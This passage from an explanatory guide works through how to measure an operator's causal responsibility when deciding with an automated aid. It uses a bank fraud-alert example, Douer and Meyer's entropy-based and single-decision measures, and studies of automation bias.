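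The trial had no group working without AI, though, so part of the difference could come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice misleading the second. Chanda and colleagues' study of CORA includes a comparison without AI, because its 46 physicians answered each question alone before they saw the system's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

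In 48 decisions, the physicians started with the right answer and CORA gave them a wrong one. They kept their own answer in 31 of these. They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician already inclined to believe an answer might read its sources more generously. The pattern still matters for an inquiry, because an operator who checked the sources and found apparent support did more than one who accepted the advice without checking.

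Rates of automation bias depend heavily on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. On the same basis, Chanda and colleagues' figure would be 17 of 736 decisions, or about 2%. Among decisions where the physician was right and the system wrong, it was 17 of 48, or 35%. An investigator should use this last figure if the operator in their case was right and the system wrong. Time pressure did not make reversals more common in the pathology study, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger.

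A system's good early record can make operators defer to it more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers invented the suggestions and made many of them wrong, so the figures do not predict error rates in a clinic. Still, they suggest that an inquiry should look at the run of cases before the failure, and that experience gives operators only limited protection against wrong suggestions.

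To tell whether an operator deferred to the system or made an honest mistake, investigators ideally need the judgement she had formed before she saw its advice. Few ordinary decision logs would contain that judgement unless the designers had required operators to enter it first.

### The case that failed

One payment cannot establish how reliable the system is. In the running case the alert was right and the reviewer was wrong, so an inquiry that looked only at this payment could easily conclude that the system was reliable and that she should have trusted it. If it had looked only at one of the 54 honest payments with alerts, it might have concluded the opposite.

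An investigator needs the outcomes of all the reviewer's overrides, because even several failures can mislead if the bank investigates only the overrides that end in fraud. Suppose a reviewer combines each alert with her own evidence in the best possible way. In every 1,000 payments, 193 have alerts. She would release about 31 of these, 24 honest and 7 fraudulent. If the bank investigated only the seven that customers complained about, the system would appear to have been right every time she overrode it, although she was right in 24 of the 31 cases.

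## Calculate the operator's average share over many decisions

Knowing what the reviewer was able to do and how reliable the alerts were, the investigator can now estimate how far the bank's actions, over many payments, depended on the reviewer rather than on the alert system. Douer and Meyer's measure of this average causal share compares how hard it is to predict whether the bank will block a payment before anything is known about that payment and after the system's result is known. The uncertainty that remains after the result is known counts as the operator's share.

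### Entropy

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, measures uncertainty with a quantity called entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that anything with two possible results can have. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero, because everyone knows how it will land. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since a person who always guesses heads will usually be right. The formula is:

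H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each result, and Σ means to add the terms for all the results. For the fair coin, log₂(0.5) is −1, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For the bent coin, it is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Suppose a bag holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. The probability of heads is 75%, so the entropy of the result is 0.81 bits. A person who sees which coin was drawn faces 1 bit of uncertainty half the time and none the other half, an average of 0.5 bits. About 62% of the uncertainty (0.5/0.81) therefore remains after the draw and is resolved by the toss.

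### The measure

Douer and Meyer apply the same ratio to an operator and a system:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | the system's variables) / H(Z)

Z is the implemented action, and the vertical bar means "given". The system's variables are the measurements it took, its analysis of them and the action it selected. If an observer can learn nothing about Z from these variables, the ratio is 1 and the operator has the whole share. The ratio falls to 0 if the variables determine Z completely.

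The bank's case is simpler, because the reviewer sees only whether there is an alert and the bank always carries out her decision. With Y standing for the system's result (alert or no alert), the measure becomes:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z) = [H(Z, Y) − H(Y)] / H(Z)

H(Z, Y) is the entropy of the four possible combinations of result and action.

### The reviewer's share

The calculation needs to predict what the reviewer will do after each result, which means finding her thresholds. Douer and Meyer assume that she chooses the action with the better expected payoff. With 20 points at stake on an honest payment and 30 on a fraudulent one, she should block when her evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a fraudulent payment as from an honest one, where:

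β = (chance the payment is honest / chance it is fraudulent) × (20/30)

Both chances take into account the system's result but not her own evidence. With an alert, the chance that the payment is honest is 28% and the chance that it is fraudulent is 72%, so β is about 0.26. She should still block the payment even if her evidence is nearly four times as likely to come from an honest payment as from a fraudulent one. Without an alert, the chances are 92.4% and 7.6%, so β is about 8.1.

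The threshold on her own scale, where honest payments average 0 and fraudulent ones 1.5, is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′. The unrounded figures give −0.14 after an alert and 2.15 without one. After an alert, she releases a payment only if it looks cleaner than the average honest payment. Without an alert, she blocks it only if it looks more suspicious than the average fraud. If she worked alone, her threshold would be 1.40. (The ResQu paper puts zero midway between the two averages, so all of her thresholds are 0.75 lower on its scale.)

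These thresholds determine what happens to 1,000 payments.

| System's result | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 162 (132 frauds) | 31 (7 frauds) | 193 |
| No alert | 28 (16 frauds) | 779 (45 frauds) | 807 |
| Total | 190 (148 frauds) | 810 (52 frauds) | 1,000 |

The bank blocks 19% of all payments, so the entropy of its actions is 0.701 bits. After an alert, it blocks 84%, which leaves 0.635 bits. Without an alert, it blocks 3.4%, which leaves 0.215 bits. Weighting these by how often each result occurs gives the conditional entropy:

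H(Z | Y) = 0.193 × 0.635 + 0.807 × 0.215 ≈ 0.296

Resp(Z) = 0.296 / 0.701 ≈ 42%

The alerts remove about 58% of the uncertainty about what the bank will do, and the other 42% is the reviewer's average causal share. Her override rate is much lower, at about 6% (59 payments in 1,000). The two figures are far apart because most payments are easy to predict. An observer who guessed "released" every time, without seeing the alerts, would be right 81% of the time. There is therefore little uncertainty to begin with, and her 59 overrides account for a large part of it.

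The result also depends slightly on which of the system's variables the investigator includes. If the investigator includes the system's full score for each payment as well as whether it raised an alert, the reviewer's share falls to about 40%. Fraud is more likely when the score is very high than when it is just over the threshold, so knowing the score helps the investigator predict what the reviewer's own evidence will indicate.

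An investigator should copy the second form of the equation from the ResQu paper, because *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints it. That paper subtracts the entropy of the operator's action instead of the entropy of the system's result. The misprint would hardly matter here, because the two entropies are almost equal, but for a system with a sensitivity of 1 it would turn a share of 85% into 63%.

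### How reliability, authority and conditions combine

In the next table, the system's sensitivity and the reviewer's authority vary, and everything else stays as in the running case. Each system uses the best threshold for its own sensitivity.

| System's sensitivity (d′) | Full choice | Veto only | No override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 42% | 19% | 0% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% | 0% |

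Replacing full choice with a veto lowers the reviewer's share by 55 percentage points when the system is weak, but by only 5 when it is strong. Her share falls because she can no longer block payments that raised no alert. With full choice, she would block 103 out of every 1,000 payments this way under the weak system, because it misses most frauds and she catches many of them. Under the strong system, she would block only four. The difference is smaller in relative terms, since the veto removes about two-thirds of her share with the weak system and a little under half with the strong one.

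An operator's share of responsibility therefore depends on the system as well as on the operator's authority. A reviewer with only a veto over the weak system has a larger share (30%) than one with full choice over the strong system (12%). If a bank improved its alerts without changing its reviewers' authority, the reviewers' share would fall.

The base rate of fraud also affects the reviewer's share, but the effect depends on how the bank responds. If only 1% of payments are fraudulent and both the system and the reviewer adopt the best thresholds for that rate, her share falls from 42% to about 29%. Fraud is then so rare that she would need very strong evidence to block a payment without an alert. In 100,000 payments, she would block about 27 without an alert and 161 after one.

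If the bank instead leaves the alert threshold where it was, the system raises about 7,400 alerts in 100,000 payments, and nine in ten are false. A reviewer who knows this blocks only about 370 of the flagged payments. Her share *rises* to about 61%, because an alert is no longer a good indication of what the bank will do. An investigator who knows only that fraud became rarer cannot tell whether the reviewer's share rose or fell.

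### What Douer and Meyer prove

The first of Douer and Meyer's two general results is that the operator's share falls as the system becomes more sensitive and rises as the operator becomes more sensitive. The table shows the effect of the system's sensitivity. If that is fixed at 2, the reviewer's share is about 20% when her own sensitivity is 1.0, 42% when it is 1.5, and 55% when it is 2.0.

The second result is that the operator's share falls as the system becomes more sensitive relative to the operator, provided that both attach the same payoffs to right and wrong actions. The share approaches 0 as the ratio of the system's sensitivity to the operator's grows without limit, and 100% as the ratio shrinks towards zero. In Douer and Meyer's numerical examples, the share drops below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero once it is more than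 three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share also depends on how good they are at the task. It is 40% to 60% if both are good and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor system adds little even to a poor operator's own evidence.

The operator's share approaches 100% if the ratio shrinks because the system becomes useless, but not if it shrinks because the operator becomes extremely good. Douer and Meyer assume in their proof that an operator who relies almost entirely on her own evidence will act independently of the system's results. But a reviewer who recognised nearly every fraud would still agree with a decent alert system much of the time, since both would be responding to the same frauds. In the running case, with the system's sensitivity fixed at 2, a near-perfect reviewer's share approaches about 66%.

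The measure therefore picks up agreement as well as influence, even outside the limiting case. A reviewer who never looks at the alerts could still have a share below 100%.

### When a high share is nothing to be proud of

Entropy does not measure whether an action was sensible. The table compares five ways the reviewer could work with the same alerts and gives the points the bank would earn from 1,000 payments for each.

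| How the reviewer decides | Average causal share | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every alert | 0% | 7,080 |
| Combines the alerts with her own evidence in the best way | 42% | 7,590 |
| Ignores the alerts and uses only her own evidence | 91% | 5,950 |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | −1,000 |
| Does the opposite of what the system indicates | 0% | −9,080 |

The coin-tosser has very poor results but the highest share, higher even than that of the reviewer who works carefully from her own evidence. The coin-tosser's actions are unrelated to the alerts, so knowing the alerts does not reduce the uncertainty about what she will do. The formula cannot distinguish uncertainty that comes from judgement from uncertainty that comes from a coin.

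The objection is sound if someone reads the share as a measure of skill or useful contribution. It is weaker if they read it as a measure of causation. The coin-tosser does determine what happens to each payment, and the bank's losses come from her way of deciding, so her contribution can be large even though it is harmful.

In their 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer also give a way to detect such an operator. They compare her measured share, which is calculated from what she did, with the theoretical share that a rational operator would have in the same circumstances. The coin-tosser's measured share would be 100%, against a theoretical 42%. A large gap means that the operator used the system badly, or that someone has the system's sensitivity or hers wrong. The comparison also worked in one of their laboratory tests, where participants who were poor at the task took a 46% share with a strong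 system, when 12% would have been best, and did worse than the system alone.

The reviewer who overrules the system on every payment does enormous damage, but her share is zero, because anyone who knows the system's result can predict exactly what she will do. The formula measures only the variation in her decisions that the system's result doesn't explain, so it misses any influence she has through a fixed rule, even one she chose herself. Such behaviour would be obvious from the log, and an investigator should look at the four counts behind a share before using it.

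### When a share of zero hides careful work

A less absurd version of the same problem arises for a reviewer who investigates every payment thoroughly and always ends up agreeing with the system. Her share is zero, the same as that of a reviewer who clicks through the alerts without reading them. Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper cites an even plainer case, from Horowitz and Scharre, of a weapons operator who sits in an isolated room and authorises a shot whenever a light comes on. Few people would put the careful reviewer in the same category as that operator.

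An operator's average share is sometimes zero. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli dairy where sensors indicate when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. If a sensor fails, an operator who trusts it pumps detergent into a full container. The researchers calculated from the factory's records that 99.975% of the "empty" alerts were true. Operators estimated that they could tell a container's state from memory about 90% of the time.

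Suppose an alert appears and the operator thinks the container still holds milk. It is still 99.8% likely to be empty. Checking delays production, which costs 750 shekels if the alert is true, so the expected cost is about 748 shekels. If she starts the cleaning, she risks losing 5,040 shekels, but the expected cost is only about 11. She should therefore comply even when she doubts the alert. An operator who always complies adds nothing to the system's result, and Douer and colleagues put her share at zero.

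That conclusion depends on treating her memory as a hunch that is right nine times in ten. An operator who had filled that container half an hour earlier would have much better evidence. Under the paper's costs, checking becomes worthwhile when her evidence is about 600 times as likely if the container is full as if it is empty. A clear, recent memory might be that strong. Such occasions would be rare enough to leave her average share close to zero, but that average would be a poor guide to her share on one of them.

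Unlike the dairy operator, the careful reviewer at the bank has good enough evidence of her own to decide the matter. Either she or the system could have decided it alone, so the measure assigns her no responsibility. Other measures of causal responsibility have the same weakness. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) examines a measure that scores a road user by how many possible moves they take away from someone else. In one simulated scene, a robot and a pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed still, the other would still have blocked those moves, so each scores zero, even though together they restrict the second pedestrian.

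They propose scoring the group first, then ranking its members by the influence they have alone and in combination. A review board could similarly record that the reviewer and the alert system together determined the bank's actions, and that neither was needed once the other had given its answer. This would be more accurate than a score of zero alone, although it would not divide responsibility between them.

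Information theorists have tried to divide such overlaps directly. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a method, now called partial information decomposition, for sorting the information that several sources provide about a result. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) describes the three kinds that such methods separate: redundant information, which is available from either source; unique information, which comes from one source alone; and synergistic information, which is available only from the sources together.

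All three can occur at the bank. For the careful reviewer who always agrees, everything is redundant. In the running case, synergy arises when the reviewer's evidence falls between her two thresholds, as it does for about 572 payments in 1,000. She blocks a payment that scores 1.0 on her scale if there is an alert and releases it if there is not, so neither her score nor the alert alone is enough to predict the action.

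Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the operator's unique contribution, but in these terms it is the sum of the unique and synergistic parts. It leaves out the redundant part, which in effect gives the system all the credit for anything that the operator and the system could each have supplied alone.

A full decomposition would not give the investigator a settled alternative, because methods differ in how much of the information they assign to each category, as *On the Structure of Information* notes. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the properties researchers have wanted in such a method and finds that some of them are incompatible. A board that split the overlap 50:50, or in any other proportion, would be choosing a convention.

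A simpler check is to run Douer and Meyer's formula in the other direction and calculate how much uncertainty about the reviewer's action remains when the investigator knows her evidence but not the system's result. The result is 100% for the reviewer who never looks, because she has no evidence from which to predict her actions, and zero for the careful reviewer who always agrees, because her own judgement already predicts every action. The reversed calculation separates these two reviewers, whom the original treats alike. It requires a record of what the reviewer concluded before she saw the alert, which most banks will not have.

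In the running case, the reversed calculation gives the system a share of about 59%, compared with the reviewer's 42%. These add up to nearly 100% only by coincidence. For the careful reviewer who always agrees, the two shares add up to zero. It would therefore be a mistake to report that the reviewer was "42% responsible" and the system "58% responsible", because the two shares don't have to add up to 100%.

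### When the uncertainty is not hers

Douer and Meyer assume that nothing inside the combined system adds noise or blocks information. On that assumption, anything the system's variables don't explain must come from the operator. The missed deadlines described earlier and faulty equipment both violate the assumption.

Suppose the reviewer follows every alert, but the bank's payment software randomly fails to carry out 5% of her blocks. Her share should be zero, but the formula counts the software's failures as hers and gives her a share of about 8%.

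The problem is easy to fix if the bank logs both her entries and what happened to the payment. The investigator can then calculate her share from her entries and treat the software as a separate contributor. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) offers a more general method, which separates the information that each part of a causal chain adds from the information it inherits from earlier parts. This method would attribute the bank's random failures to the software. However, it needs a causal model of the whole process, and an investigator who has one probably already knows that the software is failing.

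The measure also does not show who caused the losses. In the running case, the reviewer who uses the alerts well has a 42% share in the bank's actions, and the bank releases 52 frauds in every 1,000 payments. It would have released 61 if it had only followed the alerts. Her involvement also reduces the number of honest payments blocked from 54 to 42. Holding her responsible for 42% of the fraud losses would penalise her for work that reduced them.

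The formula would give a worse result if it used the loss instead of the action. Suppose Z records whether the bank released a fraudulent payment. For the reviewer who follows every alert, the ratio is about 94%, because the alerts do little to predict which of the unflagged payments are fraudulent. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the fraudsters, but the formula would assign it to a reviewer who had no effect on any decision.

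### Stable conditions, known error rates and a rational operator

Douer and Meyer's requirement of stable conditions matters because a change partway through the record can distort the share. Suppose the reviewer follows every alert for three months, then spends a fourth month under an instruction to release everything. Her share is zero for the first three months and undefined for the fourth, because the bank's actions do not vary that month, leaving no uncertainty to divide. But if an investigator pools all four months, the formula gives her a share of about 26%, which reflects the change of instruction rather than her judgement.

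Dividing the record at every known change of rule, software or staffing avoids this error. For gradual changes, such as a new reviewer learning the job, Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly and checking whether it stabilizes. Short periods make the result less reliable, though, because they contain few overrides. At the running case's rates, 100 payments would include only about six, and one or two more or fewer would change the result considerably.

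The model also assumes that the operator knows the system's error rates and combines its results with her own evidence in the best possible way, though real operators often do neither. Only the theoretical share depends on these assumptions. To calculate the measured share, an investigator needs four counts from the log: payments blocked with an alert, released with an alert, blocked without one, and released without one. The investigator doesn't need to know whether the reviewer was rational or well informed, or which payments were fraudulent.

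When the two shares differ, the investigator needs to find out why. If the bank misled the reviewer about the alerts' error rates, her measured share might be well above the theoretical one through no fault of hers. The investigator can test this by recalculating the theoretical share with the error rates the bank gave the reviewer. If the new figure matches her measured share, she was probably acting sensibly on bad information.

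The theoretical share is also probably too high for a reviewer who mostly rereads the data behind the score, because she adds less new information than her sensitivity suggests. If her evidence is just the system's score shown on another screen, the general formula gives her a share of zero.

Finally, the investigator must estimate how good the operator is at the task, and the calculated share can change substantially with that estimate. Douer and Meyer say that the exact values often matter less than the ratio between the operator's sensitivity and the system's, which is true when one is far better than the other. In the running case they are fairly close, and if the bank knew only that the reviewer's sensitivity was between 1.0 and 2.0, her share could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

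The bank can narrow this range by asking her to judge a set of past payments without seeing the alerts. To calculate her sensitivity, the bank converts her hit rate and false-alarm rate to standard deviations on a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. If she blocked 54% of the frauds and 8% of the honest payments, the converted values would be 0.10 and −1.41, and her sensitivity would be about 1.5. Without such a test, the bank should report the whole range of shares, because a board could easily see her part in the decisions differently at 20% than at 55%.

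## Judge a single decision that ended badly

The reviewer's 42% share is an average, so it does not measure how much the release of this one payment depended on her. Nobody can recalculate the share for that payment alone, because it is based on entropy, which depends on how often different results occur.

For single decisions, Douer and Meyer proposed two other measures in 2023. The information share (Resp(x_a)) is the weight of the operator's own evidence, relative to the system's, in the best estimate available to her. The reasonableness score (Rsnble) is how close her action came to the best action, given what she knew at the time. Both apply only when the operator's choice determined the action taken. When a car brakes without the driver's involvement, Douer and Meyer put the driver's contribution at zero.

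### Three estimates for one payment

The information share compares three estimates of the chance that the payment was fraudulent. One uses only the alert, one uses only the reviewer's evidence, and one uses both. All three start from the 20% base rate.

The alert alone gives 72%, as before. The reviewer's observation was −1.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the average honest payment and 3 below the average fraud. On a normal curve, those positions have heights of 0.1295 and 0.0044, so the observation was about 29 times as likely to come from an honest payment as from a fraudulent one. Bayes' rule then gives the other two estimates:

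P(fraud, given her evidence) = (0.20 × 0.0044) / (0.20 × 0.0044 + 0.80 × 0.1295) ≈ 0.01

P(fraud, given both) = (0.20 × 0.695 × 0.0044) / (0.20 × 0.695 × 0.0044 + 0.80 × 0.068 × 0.1295) ≈ 0.08

The same result is easier to follow in odds. The odds of fraud start at 1:4. The alert multiplies them by about 10, and her evidence divides them by about 29, which leaves about 1:11, or a probability of 8%.

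An investigator will rarely find a number like −1.5 in a case file, but needs only the ratio of 29 and can estimate it from past cases. For example, the ratio would be 29 if 58% of honest customers and 2% of fraudsters answered every question correctly in calls like hers.

### The distance between estimates

Douer and Meyer compare the estimates using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. To calculate it, the investigator averages the two estimates and finds the entropy of that average. Unless the estimates are identical, this is larger than the average of their separate entropies. The excess is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its square root is the distance:

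D(P, Q) = √( H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)] ), where M = ½(P + Q)

The distance is the same in both directions, and it ranges from 0 when the estimates are identical to 1 when each rules out everything the other allows. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that the divergence never exceeds 1 bit and that its square root behaves like an ordinary distance, so going from one estimate to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

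For the alert's estimate (72%) and the combined estimate (8%), the average is 40%, with an entropy of 0.971 bits. The separate entropies are 0.857 and 0.403, which average 0.630. The difference is 0.340, and its square root is 0.58. The same steps give a distance of 0.16 between the combined estimate and the reviewer's own. Her information share is the first distance as a fraction of the two together:

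Resp(x_a) = D(both, system only) / [D(both, system only) + D(both, operator only)] = 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16) ≈ 79%

(The unrounded distances give 78.6%.) The reviewer's share is high on this payment because the best estimate is close to what her evidence indicated and far from what the alert indicated. This is true even though the system is better than she is at detecting fraud in general. Her share would be zero if her evidence had left the alert's estimate unchanged, and 100% if the alert had left her own estimate unchanged.

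### Whether releasing the payment was sensible

The reasonableness score starts from what each action could be expected to earn, given an 8% chance of fraud:

Blocking: 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4

Releasing: 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6

If the bank released 100 payments with an alert and evidence like hers, about eight would be fraudulent, and it would still gain 760 points overall. If it blocked them all, it would lose 840. (The text of Douer and Meyer's example prints the payoff for a miss as 20, but their calculation uses −20. A positive 20 would reward the bank for releasing frauds.)

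Douer and Meyer could have scored the best action as 1 and any other as 0, but then a tiny difference in expected value would separate a reasonable action from an unreasonable one. They instead use the softmax function, a standard formula for turning the values of several options into probabilities of choosing them. Each action's score is its probability divided by that of the best action, which simplifies to:

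Score = e^(expected value of the action chosen − expected value of the best action)

Releasing the payment was the best action, so it scores 1. Blocking it would have given up 16 points, so that scores about one ten-millionth. The fraud that followed does not lower the reviewer's score, because she could not have known about it. Whether the fraud should affect how much she is blamed is a separate question about luck.

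The finding also holds even if her evidence was much weaker than estimated. To justify a release after an alert, the evidence had to be about four times as likely to come from an honest payment as from a fraud, and hers was 29 times as likely. An investigator who thinks the call provided only half as much support should still find the release reasonable.

### How the results change with the evidence

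In the next table, the alert and both sensitivities stay fixed, and only what the reviewer observed changes. The last column gives her score if she chooses the worse action.

| Her observation | Chance of fraud, her evidence only | Chance of fraud, both | Information share | Better action | Score of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1% | 8% | 79% | Release | About 0 |
| 0 | 8% | 45% | 38% | Block | 7% |
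| 0.75 | 20% | 72% | 0% | Block | About 0 |
| 1.5 | 44% | 89% | 30% | Block | About 0 |
| 3.0 | 88% | 99% | 64% | Block | About 0 |

An observation of 0.75 is equally likely from either kind of payment, so it adds nothing to the alert and her share is zero. Her share rises as her evidence gets stronger in either direction. The second row is awkward for an inquiry because she should have blocked the payment after an alert, even though it looked like an average honest one and the chance of fraud was only 8% on her own evidence alone.

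The system's sensitivity matters less when the reviewer's evidence is this strong. With the observation at −1.5, her share is 85% if the system's sensitivity is 1, 79% if it is 2 and 69% if it is 3. Douer and Meyer found the same pattern across a wide range of sensitivities. When the evidence against an alert was strong, the operator's share was usually between 80% and 100%, and it dropped only when a poor operator worked with a good system.

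A more sensitive operator usually has a larger share of the responsibility, but not always, because the same score can be weaker evidence of fraud for her. If a reviewer's sensitivity is 1.5, a fraud is three times as likely as an honest payment to produce a score of 1.5. If her sensitivity is 3, the average fraud scores 3 on her scale, so 1.5 is halfway between the averages for honest and fraudulent payments and isn't evidence either way. An investigator therefore can't assume that the same raw score is equally strong evidence for two reviewers.

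Reasonableness scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1. Douer and Meyer give one example of an intermediate score, where the operator's sensitivity is 1.35, the system's is 1.5 and the observation is 0. Blocking is slightly better in this case, and they report a score of 78% for releasing. Their stated settings give about 86%, because the chance of fraud is 40.3% and releasing loses only 0.15 points compared with blocking.

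### Ideal evidence and actual choices

The information share describes how a rational operator would have combined the evidence, which may differ from what this reviewer did. If she had set her own evidence aside and blocked the payment because of the alert, her share would still have been 79%. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the measure is a benchmark and that investigators normally see only the action, which is partly why they added the reasonableness score.

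Experiments suggest that people often use automated advice much less well than they could. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the useful information in a task was reflected in people's decisions. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of it, unaided human decisions about 15%, and decisions made with the AI's help only about 30%, so people would have done better to copy the AI. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that an algorithm's help improved participants' accuracy in a face-matching task, but on average they remained less accurate than the algorithm alone. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* suggests one possible reason, which is that operators treat an aid as a teammate. They follow some of its advice but also try to contribute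 themselves, and so give the advice too much or too little weight.

A bank could ask a reviewer to record a probability of fraud before she acts, to find out how she weighed her evidence. The investigator could then use the reviewer's estimate instead of the ideal one. If she had recorded 30%, she would have given the alert much more weight than it deserved. She would still have made the right decision to release the payment, because blocking only becomes better at 40%, but her share would fall to 49%.

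### When 50% or 79% means little

If the alert and the reviewer's evidence lead to the same estimate, the formula gives each of them half. Suppose her observation had been 2.3, which alone implies a 72% chance of fraud, the same as the alert. Together they imply 96%. Her share is 50%, but either piece of evidence alone would have justified blocking. A board that read 50% as "half the decision was hers" would miss this, and a counterfactual test would show it better. If neither source provides any information, all three estimates are the same, both distances are zero and the share is undefined.

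A high share can also come from differences too small to matter. In a queue with 1% fraud, suppose the system raises no alert and the reviewer's evidence is ten times as likely to come from an honest payment. The estimated probability of fraud is 0.33% from the system alone, 0.10% from her evidence alone and 0.03% from both. Her share is 74%, almost as high as in the running case, although releasing the payment was the obvious choice on any of the three estimates. Douer and Meyer recommend reporting both distances, here only 0.03 and 0.01, so that readers can see when the differences are this small.

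The percentage also depends on the choice of distance. According to *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017), any positive power of the divergence up to one half is a true distance, so the square root is one choice among many. The reviewer's share would be 66% with the fourth root and 90% with the plain difference in percentage points. Comparing the strength of the evidence directly, by taking logarithms of the factors 29 and 10, gives her 59%. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon share, this figure does not change with the base rate. All these methods give the reviewer more than half, so a board can rely on that conclusion, but not on the difference between 79% and, say, 70%.

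### When the evidence overlaps

The combined estimate of 8% assumes that the reviewer and the system observed unrelated features of the payment. If the features overlap, multiplying the two factors counts some of the evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. Its example is a physician who counts a test result twice because they do not realise that the AI's recommendation already takes it into account. In the paper's mathematical model, people who make this mistake can decide worse with an informative but weak AI than with no AI, if the overlap is large enough.

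When the reviewer's observation and the system's score both point towards fraud, overlap between them makes the combined evidence weaker than it looks. If their correlation were 0.5 among payments of the same kind, the 96% in the earlier example would fall to 86%.

In the running case the sources disagree, so overlap has the opposite effect. A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of fraud from 8% to 18%. If the system had partly seen the same reassuring features as the reviewer and still raised an alert, it must have detected something else very suspicious. The reviewer's information share would fall to 63%. Releasing would still be the better choice, but if the correlation were above about 0.7, the chance of fraud would pass 40% and releasing would be a mistake.

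An investigator should therefore find out what the alert was based on before giving the reviewer credit for contradicting it.

### The units of the payoffs

The reasonableness score has a more serious defect: it depends on the units of the payoffs. If the bank in Douer and Meyer's close example multiplied every payoff by ten, so that a correct decision earned 100 points and a missed fraud lost 200, the score for releasing would drop from 86% to 23%. (Their printed 78% would drop to about 9%.) Yet the same action would still be better, and by the same proportion. Switching from dollars to cents would turn a nearly perfect score into one close to zero.

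Larger units have the reverse effect. If the bank counted in units ten times as large, the payoffs in the running case would be 1, −1 and −2. Blocking the payment would then score 20% instead of almost nothing, though it would be just as poor a choice.

The softmax function needs a scale that sets how large a difference in value has to be before it matters. Researchers who study real choices often estimate this scale from data, but Douer and Meyer's formula in effect sets it at one point of whatever unit the payoffs are in. The score therefore depends on that unit and is dependable only for identifying the best action. To show how far an action fell short, an investigator can report the points it gave up as a fraction of the 20 points that blocking an honest payment costs the bank, which is the same in any currency. Blocking in the running case gave up 80% of that amount, and releasing in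 the close example gave up less than 1%.

The score also depends on whose payoffs are used. Douer and Meyer note that bank employees worry about their supervisors' trust, their status and their reputation. If the bank dismissed reviewers who released frauds, and the reviewer counted a miss as −250 points to herself, blocking would have been her best action and releasing would score 8%. The bank's payoffs are the right ones for judging whether she served the bank well. Her own payoffs would help explain a decision that looks too cautious, and the bank could learn something about its incentives from them.

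The next table lists what an investigator should report beside each number, with the figures for the running case.

| Number | Report with it | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Information share (79%) | The three estimates | 72%, 1% and 8% |
| | The two distances | 0.58 and 0.16 |
| | The range for uncertain inputs | 58% to 90% if her sensitivity was between 1.0 and 2.0 |
| | Any overlap in the evidence | 63% if the correlation was 0.5 |
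| Reasonableness score (1) | The expected values, their unit and whose they are | 7.6 and −8.4 points, to the bank |
| | The evidence needed and the evidence available | About 4 to 1 needed, 29 to 1 available |

The uncertainty about her sensitivity has a large effect on the share but doesn't change the verdict. Across the whole range, the chance of fraud is between 2% and 26%, so releasing remains the better choice.

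### The UBS losses

Douer and Meyer suggest that their measures could help judge the UBS case. The calculation would use the error rates of the bank's warning system, the employees' own ability to detect fraud, and the payoffs of right and wrong actions. Douer and Meyer do not attempt it. An investigator would first need to choose which person's decision to judge.

The resignations are a poor place to start because the reasons given for them concern role responsibility. UBS stated that the co-heads of equities were assuming "overall responsibility for the effective management of the equities business", according to InvestmentNews' *Two more UBS execs resign over trading fallout*. A memo to staff published by Private Banker International similarly describes the chief executive's departure as a personal duty. An information share would be relevant only if a particular warning had reached one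 of these executives and he had decided how to respond.

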